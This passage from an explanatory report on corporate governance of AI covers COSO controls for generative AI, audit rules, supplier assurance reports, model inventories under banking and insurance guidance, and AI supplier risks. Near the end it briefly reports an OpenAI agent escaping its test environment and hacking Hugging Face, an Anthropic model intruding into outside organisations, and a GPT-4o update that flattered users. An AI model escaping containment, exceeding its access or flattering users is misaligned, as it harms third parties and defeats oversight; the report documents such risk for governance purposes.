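The SEC requires managers to judge their company's controls against a recognised framework but does not prescribe one. According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, the most common choice is *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, whose current version dates from 2013. Its publisher, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), is a private body funded by five professional associations of accountants, auditors and financial executives.

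The framework covers a company's operations and its compliance with law as well as its reporting. It has five components and 17 principles, which COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) restates:

- control environment (principles 1–5): integrity, board oversight, clear authority and responsibility, competent staff, and accountability;
- risk assessment (6–9): clear objectives, analysis of risks, attention to fraud, and attention to significant changes;
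- control activities (10–12): controls that reduce the risks, general controls over technology, and policies that put both into practice;
- information and communication (13–15): reliable information, and good communication inside and outside the company;
- monitoring activities (16–17): regular evaluation of the controls, and reporting of deficiencies to people who can correct them.

Principle 2 requires directors to be independent of management and to oversee how management designs and runs internal control. Under the framework, a company cannot call its internal control effective if a relevant principle is missing, so neglect by the board is a control failure even when every check below board level works. This standard is far stricter than the liability test, under which AmSouth's directors owed no damages despite official criticism of their oversight.

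### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO applied its 2013 internal-control framework to generative AI in guidance released on 23 February 2026. The guidance adds no principles and is not a binding standard. Deloitte recommends treating it as an extension of the framework, not as a rulebook.

Earlier COSO guidance dealt with software bots that follow fixed rules. A generative model can give different answers to the same question, can be confidently wrong, and can change when its supplier releases an update. COSO therefore recommends treating its output as a claim that somebody must validate. The guidance sorts uses of generative AI into eight types according to what the system does, because product names change too fast. For each type it suggests controls and metrics, of which these are examples:

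| Type of use | Suggested control | Suggested metric |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from documents | Human review of low-confidence fields | Accuracy by field and document template |
| Cleaning and combining data | Automated tests of every transformation rule | Transformation error rate |
| Processing and reconciling transactions | A validated confidence threshold for automatic posting | Share of postings that staff reverse or override |
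| Running multi-step workflows | Simulation of changes before they go live | Number of conflicts between duties that should be separate |
| Forecasting and judgment | Citations for all material outputs | Average forecast error |
| Monitoring for anomalies | Two people's approval for changes to detection rules | Share of real problems caught, and share of alerts that are real |
| Retrieving and summarising information | Human review before strategic or public use | Share of summaries that need correction |
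| Working with people through chat | Verification before output enters official records | Number of data leaks |

One product can fall into several types. An assistant that summarizes board papers belongs to the seventh type. A company secretary could check its summaries against the originals and record how many needed correction, which would address part of Judge Lee's worry about directors relying privately on AI summaries.

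The guidance sets no acceptable error rate for any of the eight types. Companies choose their own, so a company could adopt every metric and still tolerate far too many mistakes. The guidance also gives no evidence on how well the suggested controls work.

The board's role is fairly light. Directors must have "visibility into GenAI use and associated risks", which a committee of managers from legal, compliance, IT and risk could provide. The committee would receive regular reports on adoption, risk indicators, incidents and major changes to important systems, and pass on what the directors need to know. Those overseeing AI should be able to challenge assumptions, request independent validation and order corrections. When a deficiency has a material impact, they should receive a plan and a timetable for fixing it.

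Such reports would give a board much of the information that Blue Bell's board lacked, and a repair plan with dates is the kind of record that helped Boeing's directors. But a board that got the same information without following COSO's advice would be in no worse position under Delaware law.

### One reconciliation through the five components

A corporate group might let an AI agent reconcile transactions between subsidiaries by matching the sales one records against the purchases another records, and post the matches to the ledger by itself. COSO suggests controls for this kind of use under each component of its internal-control framework.

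As part of the control environment, the group names an owner for the agent and decides who may authorise automatic posting. Nobody who can change the agent's settings should also review its work, because that person could hide a mistake or a theft.

Managers then assess the risks by working out how much money passes through the agent and how somebody might change its settings to commit fraud. They also look for "threshold creep", in which the agent is gradually allowed to post more matches without review. COSO recommends asking at this stage whether the job needs generative AI. If the two subsidiaries use the same invoice numbers, ordinary software can match them and will give the same answer every time.

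The main control activity is a confidence threshold. The agent posts a match only if its confidence score is high enough, and sends everything else to an employee with the context needed to decide. The group must test the threshold first, because a model can give high scores to wrong matches. More than one person must approve any change to the threshold. Staff also check a sample of postings afterwards and occasionally redo a reconciliation by hand.

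For information and communication, the group keeps a complete record of unattended postings, notes why employees overrode the agent and shows unresolved exceptions on a dashboard. For monitoring, managers use those records to track errors, reversals and how long exceptions wait, and to review whether results stay stable after a change.

In an example from COSO, a wrong currency setting made a reconciliation tool reject many good matches, which delayed the month-end accounts by two days. The company added a daily check of exchange rates and a dashboard for the controller. That failure was easy to notice because exceptions piled up. If an agent posted wrong matches with high confidence, there would be no exceptions to reveal the error.

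Another of COSO's examples is closer to that danger. An AI process estimated monthly expenses from past invoices, and when a supplier switched to quarterly bills, it stopped recording the monthly cost. Staff discovered the omission when they compared the month's figures with what they had expected. Counting exceptions would not have revealed it. Comparing results with expectations and redoing some of the work are old-fashioned controls, but they are probably the most useful ones for silent errors like this.

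### What Sarbanes-Oxley requires

The legal duty to assess such controls comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify with every quarterly and annual report that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances. They must also certify that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about significant control deficiencies and any fraud by people with an important role in financial controls.

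The certification also covers disclosure controls, the procedures that bring information to senior managers in time for them to decide whether investors must be told. These cover more than financial controls do, so a serious AI failure might have to be reported through them even if it has not yet affected the accounts.

Section 404 requires managers to publish an assessment of internal control over financial reporting each year. Section 404(b) also requires a separate opinion from the outside auditor, but smaller companies, called "nonaccelerated filers", are exempt (Weaver, *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*).

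Far more companies may soon be exempt from the auditor's opinion on internal controls. On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed to require it only from companies whose public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors, has been at least $2 billion for two consecutive years (Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026)). The SEC estimates that 80.8% of companies filing on domestic forms would fall below that threshold, although they represent only 6.5% of total public float (Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*). The rule was still a proposal in late October. If the SEC adopts it, a mid-sized company could hand much of its bookkeeping to AI agents without an outside auditor's opinion on the controls over them, though its managers would still have to assess those controls.

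### How AI enters the audit

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Under its standard *AS 2201*, the auditor uses the same framework as management, usually COSO's, and works from the top down. The auditor starts with the financial statements and identifies the accounts that could contain a material misstatement, an error large enough to matter to investors. The auditor then works out what could go wrong in each of those accounts and chooses which controls to test.

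Auditors examine technology as part of this process, not as a separate subject. They often follow a transaction from its beginning to the accounts, and come across an AI tool only if the transaction passes through it. A retailer's auditor could therefore look closely at a little-known tool that codes invoices and ignore the chatbot that every customer uses.

Under COSO's working definition, management relies on AI when the AI's output is part of the evidence that a financial control works. For example, a company relies on an AI tool that matches ledger entries to supporting documents if a manager approves the entries by looking only at the tool's output, but not if an employee repeats the matching for all the entries or a sample. A company that relies on AI should be able to show which model version, prompt and settings it used, how it chose its samples and how it resolved exceptions. Many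 companies will find it cheaper at first to have a person repeat the work, though this gives up some of the savings they bought the AI for.

The auditor cannot just ask staff whether a control works, because the PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as sufficient evidence. Auditors usually get the best evidence by repeating the control themselves. They also cannot infer from error-free accounts that a control works, so a supplier's claim that its tool has never made a mistake in the company's books would not replace a test.

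Parts of AS 2201 fit generative AI badly. The standard generally treats automated controls as less risky than human ones if the company controls its computer systems properly. An auditor who has tested an automated control once may be able to skip the test the next year after verifying that nothing has changed. This makes sense for a program that multiplies a balance by an interest rate. But the supplier of a generative model may change it without telling the company, and even an unchanged model may perform worse on new kinds of invoice. Using a fixed model version reduces the first problem, but companies still have to retest it on current data.

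In November 2026, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* listed no project to rewrite AS 2201. Two small changes to the standard take effect on 15 December 2026 as part of a package on audit firms' own quality control. PCAOB staff plan guidance on what they call "super intelligence", covering its use in companies' financial reporting and by auditors. Until that guidance appears, auditors must apply principles that the PCAOB adopted in 2007.

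### When a weakness becomes material

A material weakness is a control deficiency, or a combination of them, that creates a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or promptly detect a material misstatement. It can exist even if no misstatement has occurred. Suppose a manufacturer's AI agent posts $400 million of supplier invoices a year, and the auditor would consider an error of $15 million material. Employees check the invoices the agent flags but not the ones it posts. The missing check could be a material weakness even if the auditor finds no error.

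Another control can compensate for a weakness if it is precise enough. A monthly comparison of spending with budget might work if it would catch a $15 million error, but not if it would catch only errors above $50 million. Minor deficiencies can also combine into a weakness, for example if too many people can change the agent's prompts and nobody reviews its postings after a model update.

A single material weakness at year-end means the company's financial controls are not effective, and the auditor must say so publicly. The auditor must also report every material weakness to the audit committee in writing, along with any significant deficiency, which is less severe but still deserves the committee's attention. Poor oversight by the audit committee is an indicator of a material weakness, and an auditor who finds it must notify the full board in writing.

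These letters can matter in a liability suit because they prove what directors knew. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), the Court of Chancery allowed an oversight claim to proceed against directors of Kandi Technologies, a maker of electric vehicle parts. After Kandi disclosed material weaknesses in 2014, its audit committee met rarely and briefly until the company had to correct about three years of accounts. The committee's feeble response over several years, rather than the weaknesses alone, made it reasonable to infer bad faith.

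A clean opinion on internal controls covers only their state at year-end. If an AI tool made errors from March to August, the auditor may still give a clean opinion if the company fixed the controls early enough for the auditor to test them. The auditor also does not have to search for deficiencies less severe than a material weakness.

### Suppliers' control reports

The PCAOB treats a supplier's transaction-processing services as part of a company's own financial control system if they form part of the company's information system for financial reporting. Because hundreds of customers' auditors cannot all visit the same supplier, the supplier can hire an auditor to write one report for all of them, called a SOC 1 report.

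A "type 1" SOC 1 report covers the design of the supplier's controls on one date. A "type 2" report also covers tests of whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year. Only the type 2 report gives the customer's auditor evidence that the controls worked. The auditor must check that the report covers the right service and period, and read the test results. The report's conclusions may also depend on customers running certain controls of their own, such as removing former employees' access, and the auditor must check whether this customer does so.

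A report can go out of date quickly. If it covers January to September and the company's year ends in December, the auditor asks managers whether they know of any changes since September. The managers may not know that the supplier switched to a new model in November. COSO suggests that suppliers may need a specific obligation to notify customers of such changes.

Another gap arises when the supplier relies on other companies. For example, the insurer's claims assistant comes from a software firm but runs on another company's model. The rules for SOC 1 reports allow the software firm's report to leave out the model developer's controls, in which case the insurer would need a second report or other evidence. Neither report would show that the assistant assesses this insurer's claims correctly, because a supplier's auditor can test who is allowed to change the software but does not test its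 answers on every customer's data.

The insurer can close much of this gap itself by repeating a sample of the assistant's work or comparing its output with the original claim files. The PCAOB lets the auditor test these checks as evidence alongside or instead of a supplier's report. They also work when the supplier has no SOC 1 report.

Technology suppliers often provide a SOC 2 report instead. It covers security and sometimes availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of processing, but it is not designed to support customers' financial audits. Directors therefore learn very little from hearing that an AI supplier is "SOC compliant" unless they also know the type of report, its dates and what it leaves out.

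### Harm that stays outside the accounts

A financial audit may cover only part of what an AI system does. If a lender uses a scoring model to estimate how many loans will go bad, the estimate affects the lender's accounts, so the auditor may test the controls over it. The audit of financial controls does not include checking whether the model discriminates against Black applicants, because that is not a question about financial reporting. However, an auditor who comes across possible illegality has duties to follow it up.

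A chatbot that gives customers dangerous advice may be entirely outside the audit. If the company had to record refunds or expected legal costs because of the advice, the auditor might test whether the legal department passes claims on to the accountants, but by then customers would already have been harmed. COSO's framework covers operations and legal compliance, so managers can apply it to the chatbot, although section 404 does not require anyone to assess the result.

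Federal securities law requires public companies to keep internal accounting controls that, among other things, allow access to assets only with management's authorisation. In its case against SolarWinds, the SEC argued that the company's source code and databases were assets, and that its weak cybersecurity therefore broke this rule. Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, rejected the argument in July 2024. He held that the law concerned financial accounting, and reasoned that the SEC's reading would also let the agency regulate padlocks on storage sheds and background checks on night guards.

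He also dismissed a claim about disclosure controls. SolarWinds had a procedure for rating security incidents and passing serious ones to senior executives. Staff had rated two incidents too low, but he found that these mistakes did not show the procedure was defective. The same reasoning would help a company whose staff misjudged an early AI incident, as long as it had a sensible procedure for reporting such incidents to senior executives.

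Only the fraud claims about a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website survived, according to Gibson Dunn's *Dismissal of Much of SEC's SolarWinds Complaint Has Potentially Broad Implications*. The company could face trial for describing its security falsely, but it could not be tried under the accounting provision for having poor security.

In July 2025 the parties announced a settlement in principle, but it never took effect. On 20 November 2025 the SEC permanently dropped the rest of the case. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025) reports that the only condition was a waiver of claims against the government. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision as discretionary and as not necessarily reflecting the agency's position on any other case. No appeals court reviewed Engelmayer's ruling, so other judges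 are free to disagree with it.

If they follow it, a coding agent that deletes a customer database will not normally expose the company to an accounting-controls charge, however valuable the data. An agent that pays suppliers could, because payments are recorded directly in the company's books and controls to stop unauthorised payments are accounting controls on any reading.

### Internal audit

A company's internal auditors can examine any part of the business, so they could test the lender's model for discrimination or the chatbot for bad advice. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body and one of COSO's sponsors, sets their standards. Its *Global Internal Audit Standards*, in force since January 2025, require the head of internal audit to have direct access to the board. The head must base the audit plan on a risk assessment renewed at least once a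 year, and the board approves the plan. An independent assessor must review the internal audit function at least every five years.

The standards are not law and apply only to internal auditors who claim to follow them. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq does not. Even excellent internal auditors can fail to look at AI if neither they nor the board ranks it among the company's main risks.

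Two additions to the IIA's standards took effect in 2026, one on cybersecurity in February and one on suppliers and other third parties in September. Each sets a minimum list of points for internal auditors to cover when they audit that subject. The second is relevant to AI bought from outside suppliers, though it does not oblige a company to audit every AI supplier. The IIA's *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework*, revised in 2024, is voluntary guidance on auditing how a company governs and manages AI.

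Under AS 2201, outside auditors may use some of the internal auditors' work. How much they can use depends on how competent and objective the internal auditors are, and outside auditors must do more of the work themselves where the risk is high. For AI, competence may be the harder condition to meet. COSO suggests that companies may need to recruit people who understand AI into their audit, risk and compliance teams.

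Internal audit is most useful to a board when it examines systems that the outside auditor will not test. Each year, directors could have internal audit examine one or two of the AI systems most likely to harm customers or break the law, and report the results to a committee. The directors would then have to act on any report that a system was breaking the law.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

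Suppliers increasingly offer another form of assurance, certification to ISO/IEC 42001. In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published this voluntary standard for managing AI. A company that follows it must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, audit itself and correct problems. Senior managers must review these arrangements regularly. Independent firms, not ISO, certify companies. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a check each year.

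A certificate is good evidence that a company has a working process for managing AI, and it is more reliable than most suppliers' own assurances. It does not show that any particular model is accurate, safe or lawful. Certified companies can also accept very different levels of risk, because each sets its own objectives and chooses controls to match.

A certificate may also cover only the team that develops one of the supplier's products, so a customer needs to read its scope and the accompanying statement of which controls the supplier applies. Even then, a retailer that buys a certified supplier's chatbot has no independent evidence of what the chatbot tells customers.

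## Keeping an inventory of models

Tests, audits and certificates are useful only for systems that somebody has thought to check. A model inventory is a maintained record of the AI and other models a company uses or is developing, with their purposes, owners, suppliers and risks. Without an inventory, a company cannot rank its systems by risk, test the most dangerous or switch one off quickly. Suppose a developer warns its customers that one version of its model has begun revealing personal data. A retailer with a good inventory can find within minutes every product that uses that version and call the people responsible, rather than emailing every department and relying on somebody to know.

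Banks have the most experience with inventories because they used statistical models for lending and trading long before generative AI. American bank supervisors relaxed their guidance on the subject in 2026, while American insurance supervisors and supervisors in several other countries have been asking for more.

### The US banking guidance of April 2026

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. It was the main American guidance on model risk management until 17 April 2026, when the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

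The agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to produce numerical estimates from data. The definition covers a program that estimates how likely a borrower is to default, but not a spreadsheet that adds up loan balances or software that follows fixed rules, such as rejecting every application without an address.

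A bank then decides how material each model is, based on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output influences business decisions, which a bank can often measure by the size of the portfolio involved. Purpose is what the model is for, which takes judgment to assess. The agencies generally consider a model riskier if it helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. Either exposure or purpose can make a model highly material. A model that estimates losses on $20 billion of mortgages is material because of its exposure, while one that screens a few hundred transfers for money laundering may be material because of its purpose.

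Materiality is separate from the model's quality. The agencies treat complexity, weak data and doubtful assumptions as inherent risk, which a bank has to consider alongside materiality. Even an accurate model can be dangerous if staff misuse it. For example, if a bank prices business loans with a model built to predict credit-card defaults, the original test results are of little help.

A bank need only identify an immaterial model and watch for changes that would make it material. For example, a tool that staff tried out on fifty loans could be approving half the portfolio two years later. Somebody has to know about a model to judge whether it is material, so an inventory should include at least a brief entry for each minor model.

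The agencies also want banks to consider the combined risk of their models, because models that depend on each other, or share data, assumptions or methods, can fail together. Suppose a bank has three models, used to approve loans, set credit limits and predict losses, that all rely on the same estimate of customers' income. If the estimate is 15% too high, the bank will lend too much and set aside too little for the resulting defaults. Staff who validate the models separately might miss the shared problem, but an inventory that records each model's inputs would let them find everything that uses the estimate. They could also search it for every product built on the same AI model.

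The guidance has only a short passage on inventories. The agencies call it "common industry practice" to keep comprehensive information on models in use or under development. They say an effective inventory has enough information for a bank to understand the risks of its models individually and in aggregate, but they do not list what it should record. The earlier SR 11-7 said that banks should keep such a record, include recently retired models in it, and have a specific party maintain it.

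### Limits of the guidance

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine-learning models remain covered. The guidance therefore covers a bank's default-prediction model but not an agent that reads a customer's application, consults that model and sends a refusal, although the agent has more opportunities to do harm. The agencies leave banks to choose suitable controls for the excluded tools through their own risk management.

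They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. They state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe or unsound practices.

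SR 26-2 assigns no tasks to a bank's board of directors. Under SR 11-7, the board and senior management were responsible for setting up the framework for managing model risk. Senior managers were supposed to report regularly to the board on significant risks, both from individual models and in aggregate, and directors were supposed to ensure that the total stayed within their tolerance. Bank directors now have to look for such instructions mainly in general supervisory rules and the oversight duty in company law.

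The change probably makes little difference to directors' personal liability. In the SolarWinds case, the Delaware court did not treat breaches of non-binding cybersecurity guidance as violations of law, and it would presumably treat breaches of SR 26-2 the same way. But if credit models are central to a bank's business, its board still needs some way to stay informed about them, because a bank can break lending law with a model that no supervisory guidance covers.

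Some bankers had hoped for more help. The American Banker commentary *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that banks must work out for themselves how to handle agents. Another, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, suggests that the agencies left generative AI out because any fixed framework would soon be out of date. The software vendor CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026) claims that examiners already ask every bank how it governs the excluded systems. That is plausible, but CIMCON has a commercial interest in worrying banks.

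According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to request information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They had apparently not done so by early December 2026.

### Regimes that ask for more

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its statement on model risk, SS1/23, since May 2024. It covers British banks, building societies and large investment firms permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its definition of a model includes those with qualitative outputs, so a system that produces text can count. Firms should keep a comprehensive inventory of their models, and the board should approve the policy on model risk, set the firm's appetite for that risk and receive regular reports. Each firm should also make a named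 senior manager responsible for the overall framework. British regulators can fine senior managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area, so SS1/23 comes closer than SR 26-2 to making individuals personally liable.

Canada's rules are the most specific about the inventory itself. *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers and branches of foreign banks. The 2017 version it replaces covered only deposit-taking institutions, according to *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions New E-23 Model Risk Management* (Austin and Ariganello, 2026). Some institutions wanted a narrower definition of a model, but OSFI kept it broad. The definition includes AI and machine-learning methods, with no exception for generative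 AI.

Under E-23, an institution should periodically survey the whole business for models, including those from suppliers. It should record six things about every model it identifies:

- an ID number;
- a name and description;
- a risk rating;
- an owner;
- a developer;
- an origin, such as in-house or from a vendor.

If the risk is more than negligible, the model goes into the formal inventory with eleven further details, including its version, data sources, approved uses, limitations and dependencies. Senior managers are responsible for reporting model risk to the board. E-23 is guidance rather than legislation, but it does not include the American promise that non-compliance alone will bring no criticism.

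Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that they apply to every financial institution and to all forms of AI. The board and senior management should set the appetite for AI risk and make clear who is accountable for it. The consultation draft also made them responsible for maintaining an inventory, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*.

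Institutions have until 7 October 2027 to meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems, and another year to meet those on controls over an AI system's life cycle, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The inventory probably falls under the earlier deadline. The guidelines already cover agents, though Tan notes that MAS will consult in 2027 on whether institutions need more guidance on agents.

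States are the main regulators of American insurers. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI. Each state decides whether to issue the bulletin, which is not a law or a regulation, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* explains. *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted it by early 2026. The bulletin makes senior managers responsible for an insurer's AI programme and accountable to the board or one of its committees.

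In March 2026, regulators in twelve states began piloting a set of questions for examining insurers' AI. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), by the head of a company that sells AI to insurers, describes the questions' four parts: an inventory of AI systems by area of the business, the insurer's governance, details of high-risk systems, and the data they use. Regulators later widened the pilot to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. Under the timetable, the NAIC could consider adopting a revised version in November 2026 at the earliest.

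In the pilot, the NAIC's working group found that people sometimes used "model" and "system" interchangeably. One insurer could therefore list a claims product containing four models as one entry while another listed it as four, so comparing their totals would be meaningless. A company can avoid this problem in its own inventory by giving each system one entry and listing the models inside it.

### An entry for one agent

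The table below shows a possible inventory entry for an agent that settles delayed-baggage claims at a fictional travel insurer. Most lines cover details listed in E-23. The entry adds lines on permissions, stopping the agent, fallback and incidents because an agent can act on its own.

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID and name | CL-014, baggage claims agent |
| Owner | Head of travel claims |
| Purpose | Decides delayed-baggage claims of up to $500; never medical claims |
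| Risk rating | High: it pays or refuses customers without prior human review |
| Supplier | Software firm A |
| Underlying model | Developer B's model, version fixed on 3 September 2026 |
| Data | Claim forms, airline reports, policy terms, customers' bank details |
| Permissions | Reads claim files, sends letters, pays up to $500 a claim and $40,000 a day; cannot change policies or start other agents |
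| Dependencies | Fraud-scoring model FR-003; cloud host C |
| How to stop it | Duty manager cancels its access to payments and email |
| Fallback | Claims staff take over at 40% of normal volume; last rehearsed in May 2026 |
| Last test | 21 September 2026, on 600 past claims: 21 wrongly refused, 8 wrongly paid |
| Incidents | 18–20 August 2026: refused 212 valid claims after an airline changed its report format |
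| Next review | January 2027 |

The owner should be somebody in the business with authority to stop the agent, not just the technician who installed it. The last test should also be more recent than the current version of the model, as it is here, so that the results apply to the agent customers now deal with. If the insurer had last tested in August, the entry would look complete but describe the performance of an older version.

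The agent's permissions show how much damage it could do before anybody noticed. With a limit of $40,000 a day, a fault that went unnoticed over a three-day weekend could cost up to $120,000 in wrong payments. Wrongful refusals, like those in the August incident, have no such limit. Claims would also pile up under the fallback if staff could handle only 40% of them.

### The board's summary

Directors do not need to see sixty entries like this one. The insurer's management could give them one page each quarter:

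| Measure | This quarter | Last quarter | Explanation or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems in use | 64 | 58 | Seven added, one retired |
| High-risk systems | 9 | 8 | New tool sorts medical claims by urgency |
| High-risk systems tested on their current version | 7 | 8 | Fraud and pricing tests due by 31 October |
| High-risk systems with a rehearsed fallback | 6 | 5 | Other three due by 31 December |
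| Systems on the most common underlying model | 23 | 17 | Five are high-risk; trial of an alternative under way |
| Systems found running without approval | 3 | 5 | Two shut down, one under review |
| Incidents that harmed customers or may have broken the law | 1 | 0 | Baggage agent refused 212 valid claims; insurer paid them all by 4 September; lawyers checking whether it must notify regulators |

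The page should also name the owner of every overdue action and state any decision management wants from the board. A careful director would notice that two of the nine high-risk systems now lack up-to-date tests, when all the high-risk systems had them last quarter. The director might also ask whether managers found fewer unapproved systems because there were fewer or because they had looked less hard.

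The page also gives directors information they may have to act on. If the lawyers concluded that the refusals broke insurance law, and the agent kept making them, directors who did nothing would be in the same dangerous position as Regions Bank's board. The untested pricing tool is more like the repair work described to Boeing's directors, as long as the board has no sign that the tool is breaking the law.

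### How inventories fail

Employees often use AI that their company has not approved, a practice known as shadow AI. A claims handler might paste a customer's medical notes into a free chatbot because it writes letters faster than the official software. A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted to using it in ways that broke company policy, and more than half said they had hidden their use of AI. A questionnaire asking staff which tools they use will therefore miss much of this use, especially if they expect punishment for honest answers. Network records and expense claims can reveal some of what it misses, but not what employees do on their own phones. Giving staff an approved tool that works well probably reduces shadow AI more than warning them again.

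Few companies seem to check systematically for unapproved AI use. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2025 covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Of those with policies on governing AI, only 34% regularly checked for unapproved AI. Companies that have had a breach may not be typical, and the figure does not show how many had a complete inventory. But a company that never looks for unlisted systems has little basis for telling its board that its inventory is complete.

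Software a company has already approved can also acquire AI through an update. Suppose an employer bought a recruitment database in 2022, and the seller adds a feature in 2026 that ranks applicants. The update isn't a purchase, so it triggers no purchasing check, but the employer may now be using AI in a decision that discrimination law covers. The NAIC's pilot questions include AI built into suppliers' products, and Monitaur's *NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot*, a blog post by a vendor of AI governance software, warns that this makes the inventory wider than many insurers expect. A company can ask suppliers to announce new AI features in advance and leave them switched off until somebody has reviewed them. Because some suppliers will forget to do this, the company should also ask about AI each time it renews a software contract.

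Version changes are harder to notice because the product keeps the same name and looks the same. Some developers let customers choose between a fixed version of a model and a label that always points to the latest one. If the insurer's software uses the label, its inventory entry can become wrong when the developer releases a new version. Under E-23, institutions should update the inventory promptly when a model changes, and their monitoring should track outside changes such as version updates. A company that cannot choose a fixed version can run the same test cases every week and investigate if the answers shift. This may show that the old test results no longer apply, though it will not identify the new version.

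Agents that start other agents create a different problem. An agent investigating a suspicious claim might create a second to search public records, a third to compare photographs and a fourth to draft questions for the customer, and all of them might finish within an hour. An inventory that people update once a quarter cannot list each of these agents, and separate entries would be useless anyway. The company can instead record the parent agent, the kinds of agent it may create, how many can run at once and what permissions they can receive. Software should log each new agent and its parent automatically. The safest rule is that a new agent never receives more access than its parent, and that stopping the parent stops everything it has started. The insurer in the example avoided the problem by not letting its baggage agent start others, but it needs to enforce that restriction in the software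 because the agent might not follow an instruction in its prompt.

Companies that buy direct access to models can also compare their inventory with the supplier's bill. Each system should use its own access key, the credential that lets software call the model. If a key on the bill matches no entry in the inventory, it belongs to a system nobody has listed. This check takes little work and does not rely on employees' honesty, but it misses personal accounts and AI inside other companies' software.

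## Measuring and managing dependence on AI suppliers

An inventory shows which suppliers a company's AI systems depend on. The company still has to work out how each supplier might fail and how long the company could manage without that supplier. Boeing's directors received regular reports of this kind about the supplier that built most of each 737.

### How suppliers fail

Outages are the most familiar failure. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, disrupted thousands of websites and apps for about 15 hours. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites a major cloud outage that month, which hit numerous financial firms, as evidence of how heavily British finance relies on a few suppliers. Sometimes the fault is at a company the customer has never dealt with. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries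 traffic for many websites, cut many users off from ChatGPT and Claude, although the models were still working.

Suppliers also retire models. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that in July it would stop selling software developers access to GPT-4.5, less than five months after launching it. A company that had tested a product on GPT-4.5 had three months to retest it on another model.

A model can also start behaving differently while it remains on sale. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and began withdrawing it three days later. That August and September, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. In the worst hour, they affected about 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. The model's version had not changed, so choosing a fixed version did not protect customers.

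AI prices have mostly fallen, but a customer's bill can still jump. In June 2025 Google doubled the price of text sent to its Gemini 2.5 Flash model, from 15 to 30 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The price of the model's answers rose from 60 cents to $2.50 for customers who did not use its reasoning mode, and fell from $3.50 to $2.50 for those who did.

A breach at a supplier can expose its customers' data. In August 2025 hackers stole access credentials from Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites, and used them to copy records from those companies' customer databases. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. AI agents were the intruders in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform from which companies download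 AI models, and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The European Commission's AI Office demanded more information from both developers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early as December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Companies that rely on either developer therefore have regulatory as well as technical risks to monitor.

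Finally, a supplier may stop selling to a customer. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a maker of coding tools. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice.

### The US government's break with Anthropic

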